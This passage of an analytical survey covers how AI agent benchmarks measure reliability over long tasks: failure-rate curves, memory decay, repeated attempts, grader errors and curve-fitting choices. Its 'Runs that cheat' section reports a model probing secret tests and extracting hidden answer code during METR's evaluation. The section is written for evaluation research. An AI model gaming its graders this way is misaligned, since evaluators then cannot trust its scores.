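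Under this model, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one free parameter instead of two. He left a formal statistical comparison for further work.

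A constant failure rate fit humans less well. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes. But the human curve also pools people of different ability, so even if each person had a constant failure rate, the pooled success rate would fall more slowly than a single constant rate predicts.

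### Faster and slower decay

A second parameter, $k$, lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

This is the *Weibull* curve from survival analysis. With $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant. With $k < 1$, it falls as the task goes on, as it would if agents that understood the task at the start rarely failed later. With $k > 1$, it rises, as it would if early errors caused later ones. The table compares three invented agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

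| | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 6-minute task | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 3 seconds | 52 seconds | 3.6 minutes |

The case for sustained-load testing is strongest if $k$ is above 1, because the agent then does very well on short tasks but almost never finishes long ones. If $k$ is below 1, extrapolating from short tasks at a constant rate underestimates the agent's performance on long tasks.

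Ord changed his mind in February 2026, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. He drew on Weibull curves that another researcher had fitted to METR's data, in which $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. He also warned that METR's log-logistic curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull curve, although their estimates of the longest task that an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

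Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a time-horizon curve cannot show a declining failure rate. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate on every task, but a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It would succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 20% success at two hours, but the agent would succeed on 36%, because nearly all its successes at that length would come from the tasks with the four-hour half-life. The combined curve flattens even though the failure rate stays constant within every task. Zhao proves that the same log-logistic curve is compatible with failure rates that rise within every task.

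Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 60-minute task does. More generally, two successes at length $t$ are as likely as one at length $2^{1/k}t$, and the multiplier $2^{1/k}$ is below 2 if the failure rate rises. Zhao estimated this multiplier from METR's published runs. No model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling rate. For all five leading models in METR's older task suite, the intervals from runs launched at different times indicated a rising rate. The newer suite gave this result for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way, but for none of ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people.

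The analysis relies on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The most important is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so an apparent rise in the failure rate might only mean that longer tasks are disproportionately difficult. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. The analysis is still a good reason not to treat the declining rate as established.

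In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Khanal, Tao and Zhou tested how success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided evenly among four lengths, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs. With the ReAct scaffold, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, then 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% as the tasks got longer. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while three models that started slightly lower stayed near 80%.

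How much scores fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. On a measure that gives partial credit, average scores in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. An agent may need just four to eight tool calls for a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes, so human time is a poor guide to how many chances the agent has to fail.

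Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than $p^n$ for most models, but their evidence is weak. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. They count a long task as four short ones, which gives a baseline of $0.758^4 = 33\%$. But their long tasks take a human at least 30 minutes and their short ones at most five, so a long task should count as at least six short ones. That lowers the baseline to at most $0.758^6 = 19\%$, which the model beat. DeepSeek V3 beat the baseline even with a ratio of four, solving 85% of long tasks against a predicted 74%. The runs also had a budget of only 120,000 input tokens, far below the budgets in AISI's tests, and some failures on long tasks may be runs that the budget cut off.

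### Errors that stay in the work

Long tasks in these studies differ from short ones in difficulty as well as length. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) keeps difficulty roughly constant by asking models to make an edit and then reverse it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers need no answer key. For each of 52 professional fields, they wrote a program that scores how much of the content survives. Ten of these round trips make a relay of 20 edits.

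The documents were mostly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and each model also received related files it didn't need. All 19 models lost content. The last column below is $p^n$, the predicted score if every round trip loses the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
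| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

Laban and colleagues emphasise GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which were level after two edits and 16 points apart after twenty. Their introduction goes too far in presenting this as a general failure of short tests to predict long ones. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between scores after two edits and after twenty is 0.97, so the short test ordered the models well. But it did not show how much damage even the best models would do, or the large gaps that would open between some models that had looked equal.

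All 19 models also lost content more slowly than the constant-rate prediction. This is partly a mixture effect like the one in Zhao's argument, since 17 of the models preserved Python files almost perfectly while damaging most other kinds. Another reason is that a model can't lose the same paragraph twice. Losses still continued in longer relays. GPT-5.4 had fallen below 60% after 100 edits, although it lost much less in the second half of the relay than in the first.

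Every edit ran in a fresh session, so no model had to work with a long history. The decline came from damage left in the document, which became the input for the next edit. Small errors contributed little, since about 80% of the total loss came from single round trips that each lost at least 10 points. About half of Opus 4.6's relays had no such failure. Someone who delegates this work gets either a nearly intact document or a badly damaged one, so the average score doesn't represent either outcome.

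Laban and colleagues' strongest evidence for sustained-load testing comes from varying document length and the presence of irrelevant files. Every extra 1,000 tokens of document length lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after twenty. Removing the irrelevant files raised the score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 after twenty. Evaluators who stopped after two edits might reasonably conclude neither condition matters much.

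### Full and summarised memory

An agent that works for weeks can't keep its whole history in context, so its scaffold has to summarise, store and search that history, or have the model take notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tests ten such memory systems. It uses "aging" to mean the agent's loss of reliability as its history builds up, although the model doesn't change. Simulated users mention facts over 50 sessions, revise some of them, and bring up many similar facts about other people and projects. At ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers questions with known answers. This is a sustained-load design because the kind of question stays the same while the history grows.

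The table shows three kinds of loss for four of the systems. In each cell, the left figure is for GPT-4o mini and the right is for the much newer GPT-6 Luna. Lower is better. "Forgotten" is the share of facts no longer in memory at the end, "crowded out" is the drop in accuracy on facts still in memory, and "outdated" is the share of revised facts for which the agent gave an old value.

| Memory system | Forgotten | Crowded out | Outdated |
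|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% | 57% / 54% |
| Notes that the model manages | 76% / 9% | 17% / 3% | 50% / 6% |
| Summary | 88% / 56% | 15% / 21% | 56% / 13% |
| Consolidated memory | 88% / 97% | 16% / 17% | 19% / 4% |

The system that searches the raw history never deletes anything, but as similar entries accumulate, it retrieves the wrong client's budget or last month's diet. The systems that rewrite their memory keep up with changes better but lose facts that nobody has revised. A strong model given the full history answers nearly all the questions correctly, so most of these errors come from the memory system. The exception is questions about how often a value has changed, which models get wrong even with the full history.

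Summarising can also help. In the label-budget experiments on agents that stop early, compaction every 40,000 tokens raised scores. The two results are compatible because a summary removes both clutter and detail. An agent that is trying out prompts can lose most of its old attempts without harm, but an assistant that has lost a client's budget will probably give the wrong number.

### Runs that never recover

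*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and tells a helper agent when to restock. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store notes. Each model ran five times and was scored on its final net worth.

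Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, well above the $844 that the only human player reached in five hours. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended, Sonnet 82% of the way through and GPT-4o 50%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are of historical interest, but the logs clearly show how models fail in long runs.

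In a typical failure, the agent received an email with a delivery date and told its helper to restock on the morning of that date. The helper reported an error because the goods would not arrive until later in the day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft, and tried to report it to the FBI. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began typing its commands as ordinary text, so they had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. This pattern, in which later steps build on one small misreading, breaks the independence assumption behind $p^n$, because a failed step makes the next failure much more likely.

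A full context window explains little of this. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.17 across nine models. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

Many runs also failed early. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days in four of its five runs and ended the other with a high net worth. With this pattern, the failure rate falls over time, because the runs that get past the first delivery are those in which the model was able to handle it.

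Khanal and colleagues tried to detect such collapses automatically by flagging a "meltdown" when an agent's last five tool calls were unusually varied. Two of their best models had the highest rates, 19% and 13% of the longest tasks. The researchers attribute this to capable models trying more ambitious plans, but a simpler explanation is that the measure is wrong. An agent passes their threshold only if its last five calls use at least four different tools, which may be sensible, while an agent stuck repeating one command scores zero. The o3-mini run above would never have triggered the flag, because the agent had stopped calling tools.

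### Checking, newer models and better scaffolds

Some of this decay is avoidable. If a checker catches a share $c$ of failed steps and the agent then retries once, a step that originally failed with probability $\varepsilon$ now fails with probability

$$\varepsilon(1-c) + c\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a perfect checker, the agent completes 100 steps 99% of the time instead of 37%, and the half-life rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. With a checker that catches 90% of failures, it completes them 90% of the time, and with one that catches half, 60%. Long runs are therefore feasible where checking is easy and reliable, as with code that has good tests, but remain risky where a wrong result looks like a right one, as in a corrupted recipe. The formula also assumes that the retry is independent of the first attempt. The vending agents would have violated this assumption,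 since they kept acting on the same mistaken premise.

Khanal and colleagues call decomposition, or splitting a long task into short ones, the most effective remedy. They calculate that it would gain DeepSeek V3 about 13 points and Qwen3 30B about 42. But they assume the whole task succeeds as often as one short segment. If each segment succeeds with probability $p$ and nothing is checked, all $n$ segments succeed with probability only $p^n$. The gain therefore depends on verifying every segment and repeating the failures, which they didn't test. Restarting with a fresh agent has better support, since handoffs raised scores in the label-budget experiments. Giving an agent the means to check its work isn't enough. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files and running code, all four damaged the documents more than they had without the tools, though GPT-5.4 lost only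 3 extra points.

Newer models sustain their performance longer. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. But short tests still overstate how well the newer model performs, since it had kept 94% after two edits. A better model also improves only the parts of the work that it does itself. In the memory experiments, GPT-6 Luna forgot far less than GPT-4o mini when the model wrote its own notes, but it had no advantage when a search index selected the passages it saw.

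The most serious objection to treating a sustained-load score as a fact about the model is that the scaffold causes part of the decay. In the duration study, six of ten models scored lower on longer tasks with a scaffold that gave the agent a notepad than with plain ReAct, and the other four showed no clear difference. Zhu and colleagues locate the loss by asking the same questions three times, first with the agent's own memory, then with a perfect search of whatever the agent stored, and finally with the original passages. Errors that disappear at the second stage came from the search, those that disappear only at the third came from the agent failing to store the fact properly, and any that remain came from the model that reads the passages.

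Companies will also replace the model inside an agent that is already in use, and a test that always starts with an empty memory can't measure the effect. Zhu and colleagues swapped the model at session 30 and compared each run with one that had no swap. Search-based memories were nearly unaffected, but memories rewritten by the model often lost facts they had kept until then. In the worst case, the loss was 64 percentage points greater than without the swap. Losses sometimes occurred even when the replacement was the stronger model.

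## Attempts, feedback and scoring rules at equal compute

With the same token budget, one evaluator may grade an agent's first answer while another gives credit if any of twenty answers is correct. One may use the budget for a single long run and the other for ten short ones. Of the sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 46% did not state how many answers a run may submit.

### Several answers in one run

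In their main experiment, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. The table compares the share of runs whose first submission was correct with the share with a correct submission at any point. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the team counted a score above the median as correct.

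| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first submissions were correct with or without oracle feedback. Further submissions raised the success rate to about 33% without feedback and nearly 50% with it. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model had settled on an answer, right or wrong, and kept submitting equivalent ones. An agent that learned its answer was wrong had a reason to keep looking, and successful runs with oracle feedback used slightly more submissions. In a regression with the task held fixed, oracle feedback clearly raised the success rate only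 on this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro.

The gains without feedback also depend on an answer key, because a run keeps credit for a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it. A user without a key would have to pick the right submission. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had another model choose among the submissions, and on some benchmarks this recovered much of the difference.

The table may also overstate how much a single-answer rule lowers scores. An agent with 999 submissions has little reason to check its first one carefully. If it had only one, it might use more of its tokens to check its answer before submitting.

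### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can also divide the tokens among several independent runs and report pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two methods using the runs they already had. For a total budget of $B$ tokens, they counted a task as solved if any of $k$ runs found a correct answer within its first $B/k$ tokens. With a budget of 10 million tokens, for example, pass@10 covers the first million tokens of each of ten runs.

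| Benchmark | One long run (pass@1) | Ten short runs (pass@10) | Gain (points) | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |

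Let $p(b)$ be the chance that one run solves a particular task within $b$ tokens. If the runs are independent, ten short runs beat one long run when

$$1 - \big(1 - p(B/10)\big)^{10} > p(B).$$

If the long run succeeds 60% of the time, each of the ten short runs needs only about a 9% chance of success for at least one of them to succeed as often. A model that can answer an expert question in a few thousand tokens meets this condition easily. An agent repairing real software has to read the code, change it and test the change. If a tenth of the budget runs out before it finishes these steps, its chance is close to zero, even over ten runs. This fits the crossover budgets, which are small for the two benchmarks without tools and close to the cap for the other three.

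The team's token budget also favours short runs because it includes the history that the model rereads at every call. If each call adds $a$ tokens to the history, a run of $n$ calls uses about $an^2/2$ tokens. Cutting the budget to a tenth therefore reduces the number of calls only by a factor of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, so ten short runs make about three times as many calls as one long run with the same total budget. Compaction shrinks this advantage because it stops the history from growing indefinitely. Counting only output tokens would remove it.

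Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the compute of one long run into ten short runs. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain from ten runs was negative on all five benchmarks, ranging from −0.73 on Terminal-Bench to −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A standard protocol that used ten short runs would therefore make progress on such tasks look slower. The evidence is limited because each correlation is based on six models and the FrontierMath results on twelve tasks.

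### Finding a correct answer and submitting it

Pass@10 gives a model credit if any of its ten answers is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct one. Yang and colleagues measured how well models identify correct answers themselves, using a benchmark called SELF-POT. Its 350 tasks are 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line jobs. Five low-cost models attempted them, and Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, answered each task once as a reference.

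SELF-POT's token cap also covers the calls in which the model judges or criticises its own answers. With $B$ as the allowance for a single attempt, the procedures for mathematics and programming are:

| Procedure | How the model spends its allowance | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One answer | $B$ |
| Parallel@2 | Two answers, then a simple rule picks one | $2B$ |
| Parallel@4 | Three answers, then up to $B$ for the model to read them and pick one | $4B$ |
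| Revise@4 | One answer, a critique of up to $B$, then a revision of up to $2B$ | $4B$ |

Let $O$ be the event that at least one candidate answer is correct and $S$ the event that the submitted answer is correct. The submission has to be one of the candidates, so

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = P(O)\,P(S \mid O).$$

Pass@k measures the first factor, which Yang and colleagues call *coverage*. The second, *conversion*, is the chance that the system submits a correct answer when it has one.

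In programming, the five models made 500 attempts with Parallel@4. They produced at least one correct program in 457 attempts (91.4% coverage) but submitted a correct one in only 376 of those (82.3% conversion), for a final score of 75.2%. Answering once had scored 83.8%, so a cap four times as large had apparently lowered their score by 8.6 points.

Most of the loss came from failures in the selection step. When the model returned no valid choice, nothing was left to submit, and the evaluators counted the attempt as a failure. Yang and colleagues then replayed the same candidates under other rules:

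| Rule for choosing among three programs | Correct submissions (of 500) | Conversion | Change from answering once (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks; a failed selection scores zero | 376 | 82% | −8.6 |
| Model picks; after a failed selection, keep the first non-empty candidate | 437 | 96% | +3.6 |
| Keep the candidate that passes the most public examples | 453 | 99% | +6.8 |
| Perfect choice (pass@3) | 457 | 100% | +7.6 |

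The first two rows use the same programs, selection calls and number of tokens, but their scores differ by 12 points because of one line of code that handles a missing choice. The third rule scores higher still and costs 12–49% less because it needs no selection call. The public examples are the sample inputs and outputs that come with each problem, so any user has them.

The 8.6-point loss correctly measures the system as Yang and colleagues first built it. It is a misleading estimate of what these models can gain from more compute, because almost any engineer who saw the selection step fail would add the fallback. The team tried the other rules after seeing the results, but the risk of overfitting is small because a rule that keeps the first non-empty candidate has nothing to tune.

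In mathematics, the selection step failed in another way. Qwen3-Next had a correct answer among its three candidates on 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct one on only 30, one fewer than when it answered once. The model made valid selections of wrong answers, which no fallback can correct. Its pass@3 score would be 63%, while the complete system scores 50%. Across all five models, letting the model pick (with the fallback) gave 186 correct submissions and a three-way majority vote gave 182, a difference well within the noise. Parallel@2 could hardly help in mathematics, because two different answers tie the vote and the rule then keeps the earlier one.

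### What revision gains and loses

A model can also spend its extra tokens on criticising and rewriting one answer. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $d$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in the score is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

With $p = 0.8$, $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.1$, a model answers 80 of 100 tasks correctly at first. Revision corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 8 of the 80 correct ones, so the score falls to 78. Revision raises the score only when $p < r/(r+d)$, which is 0.75 here. A weaker model with $p = 0.5$ and the same $r$ and $d$ would gain 10 points. Revision could therefore start to lower a model's score after a developer improves its first answers but not its ability to criticise them.

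The scoring rule determines whether the loss appears in the results. In this example, the score is 80% if the evaluator grades first answers, 78% if they grade final answers, and 86% if they give credit for any correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues use the last rule for their capability curves. With oracle feedback, a run stops at its first correct answer, so $d$ is zero. The score would then be at least 86%, provided the model corrects wrong answers at least as often when it knows they are wrong as when it doesn't.

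The measured effects on static problems were very small. Only two of the five models had enough context to revise. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 46 to 48 of 60 in mathematics, and one of the two gains came from an answer that had been empty the first time. Its only loss in programming came when a critique ran out of tokens and left the final submission empty.

Revision did much more harm in the app workflows, where the model reviewed its own progress after every two steps. Flash completed 78 of the 160 workflows without these reviews and 55 with them. With reviews, it completed 11 workflows that it had failed without them, and failed 34 that it had completed. Some of these changes are random because the two sets of runs were separate, but the net loss remained statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The cause is unclear, but an agent's actions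 change its environment, so bad advice midway can do damage that later steps can't undo.

For the same reason, SELF-POT's parallel procedures draft several plans and have the agent carry out only one, instead of running several agents on a workflow and keeping the best result. These procedures mostly tested whether the models could follow the required format. At least one stage failed in 117 of 160 workflows for GPT-OSS-120B and in 159 for MiniMax M2.5, often before the agent had taken any action.

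### When the user has the same chances

Best-of-k scoring and oracle feedback give a realistic estimate when the person using the system can recognise a correct result and try again at little cost. The rules that fit differ a good deal between uses:

| Use | Can the user recognise success? | Can the user retry cheaply? | Scoring rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in software that the attacker has a copy of | Yes | Yes | Any of $k$ attempts, with oracle feedback |
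| Breaking into a live network | Yes | No, failures may alert the defenders | One attempt, or a small $k$ |
| Writing a program with incomplete tests | Partly | Yes | The candidate that passes the most tests |
| Asking for medical advice | No | Yes | The final answer of one run |
| Sending payments on someone's behalf | Often too late | No | One attempt, or all $k$ attempts correct |

McFadyen and colleagues similarly consider oracle feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, as with running code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. By that standard, the largest gain in their feedback comparison, 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, comes from a benchmark on which few users would have such feedback. That result could still be relevant to an expert who recognises a correct answer on sight but couldn't have produced it.

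Oracle feedback can also reward guessing. An agent that learns after each guess whether it was correct can solve a five-option question in at most five guesses without knowing the subject. The team therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Questions with a short numerical answer or few plausible answers have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

### Errors in the grader

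More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake in the agent's favour. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of $k$ wrong answers is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With $f = 2\%$, a model that never answers correctly still passes 18% of tasks in ten attempts.

On Humanity's Last Exam, where a small model does the grading, McFadyen and colleagues checked its decisions against those of two stronger models. It had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false acceptances would inflate the score by about 0.5 points over ten attempts, far too little to explain the 18.9-point gain from ten runs. The grader also rejected 12% of the correct answers, so some of the gain from repeated submission may come from agents that rephrased a correct answer until the grader accepted it.

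The grader for HealthBench is much noisier. Its scores differed from those of the stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale with a maximum of 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. That is true of an average, but pass@10 counts a success if any of ten runs scores above 0.38. A mistakenly high grade can therefore produce a success, while a mistakenly low one changes nothing if another run passes.

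For example, an answer that deserves 0.20 has about a 23% chance of scoring above 0.38 if the errors follow a normal distribution. With ten such answers and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Real errors cluster on particular questions, so the true inflation is smaller. Still, grading errors probably account for part of the 28.3-point gain on HealthBench, the largest in the comparison.

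The software that runs the tests also affects scores. On SELF-POT's programming problems, Opus 5.5 scored 93%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 97% with two attempts. The grading environment lacked numpy, a standard mathematics library that some of Opus's programs used. Once the evaluators added it, the same programs scored 99%.

### Runs that cheat

An agent can also attack the grader, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count the run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

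METR calculated the 50% time horizon from the same set of runs in three ways:

| How the cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule involves an assumption about what Sol would have done without the loophole. Counting the runs as failures gives no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out can also skew the estimate, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

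The estimates differ so widely because the fitted curve is nearly flat at this level. In an invented example, an agent solves 80% of 2-hour tasks, and the only other evidence comes from 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through both points gives these horizons:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 45% | 12 hours |
| 65% | 86 hours |
| 70% | 420 hours |

METR (2026) has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it measured human completion times for just five of them. With six runs per task, a change of 20 points on these long tasks amounts to about 37 runs. Changing how a few dozen runs are scored can therefore move the horizon from half a day to several days.

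METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review concerned confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

The cheating rate depends partly on the protocol. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Sol's use of intermediate submissions also points to a drawback of generous rules, because every extra submission that returns information gives the agent another way to probe the scorer. The result also depends on detection, since cheating that nobody notices stays in the data as a success. According to METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and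 several people review them before anyone changes a score.

### Refitting the same runs

Time horizons can change without any change in the agent's behaviour or in the grading. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fit. The software had been maximising

$$10 \times (\text{log-likelihood}) - \beta^2$$

when it should have maximised the likelihood alone. As METR (2026) explains in a staff note, the $\beta^2$ term penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve came out slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, which made the horizon too long. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less.

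The same note shows how sensitive the logistic fit is to failures on easy tasks. When the analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallow. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

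Other defensible choices also shorten the estimate. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, mainly because Opus does very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks in that group. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task shortened recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Across a range of reasonable curves, Opus's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

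A logistic curve with one slope for all models was the most accurate when the analyst tested each curve on groups of tasks not used in the fit. METR's standard fit gives each model its own slope, which apparently adds more noise than information. Most of these alternatives give estimates inside the published confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR (2026), written by one of the original time horizon paper's main authors, had already warned in January that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

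## Incremental and sustained designs compared

A falling score is easy to misread when difficulty, information or budget rises during a test, because something else usually changes along with the variable the evaluator meant to raise.

| What rises | Rising schedule | Constant schedule | What changes along with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Each task is harder than the last | All tasks are about equally hard | Harder tasks are usually longer, and within one run they come later |
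| Information | The instructions arrive in pieces | The whole instruction arrives at the start | The system's early guesses stay in the conversation |
| Budget | The token cap rises from one measurement to the next | Every run has the same cap | An agent that knows its cap may work differently |

### What a ladder of difficulty hides

METR's time-horizon suite and AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, both measure how far an agent gets through an ordered series of challenges. METR starts every task in a fresh run, but a single run of The Last Ones covers all 32 steps, and the agent carries its history, or summaries of it, from each step to the next. If an agent stops after 20 steps of The Last Ones, it may have reached a step it can't do, or it may have made a slip that could have happened at any step.

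The average number of steps doesn't separate these cases. Suppose agent P always completes 20 steps and always fails at the next one. Agent Q can do every step, but at each one it has a 3% chance of a mistake that ends the run. Q's average is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{32} 0.97^m \approx 20.1 \text{ steps},$$

practically the same as P's. But P never finishes, while Q finishes 38% of its runs, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding on safeguards. Publishing where each run stopped would show the difference, and the five runs per model that AISI made would be enough to tell these two extremes apart.

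Claude Mythos Preview is a real case like Q. Its average levelled off before all 32 steps, yet McFadyen and colleagues note that the same version was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. It can therefore do every step, so its incomplete runs must have another cause, such as chance errors or a long history.

An evaluator could test the effect of history directly by restoring the network to its state after step 20, giving a fresh agent the notes it needs, and letting it continue. If fresh agents got past step 21 more often than agents that had completed the first 20 steps themselves, the long run itself would be hurting performance.

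### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June, tested models on four kinds of puzzle and increased the size of each in much finer steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

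Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The models' reasoning grew longer up to about that point and then shorter, although most runs were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models face a fundamental limit on hard problems.

In a reply the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the protocol had caused the collapse. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The prompt asked for a complete list of moves, which takes about 10 tokens per move, so the answer becomes very long. The table gives the answer's length, and its last column shows how often a player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake.

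| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13. Most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen's revised text concedes that these failures came before the limit and argues instead that the models stop early on their own. Its evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model stopped and remarked that the list was getting too long.

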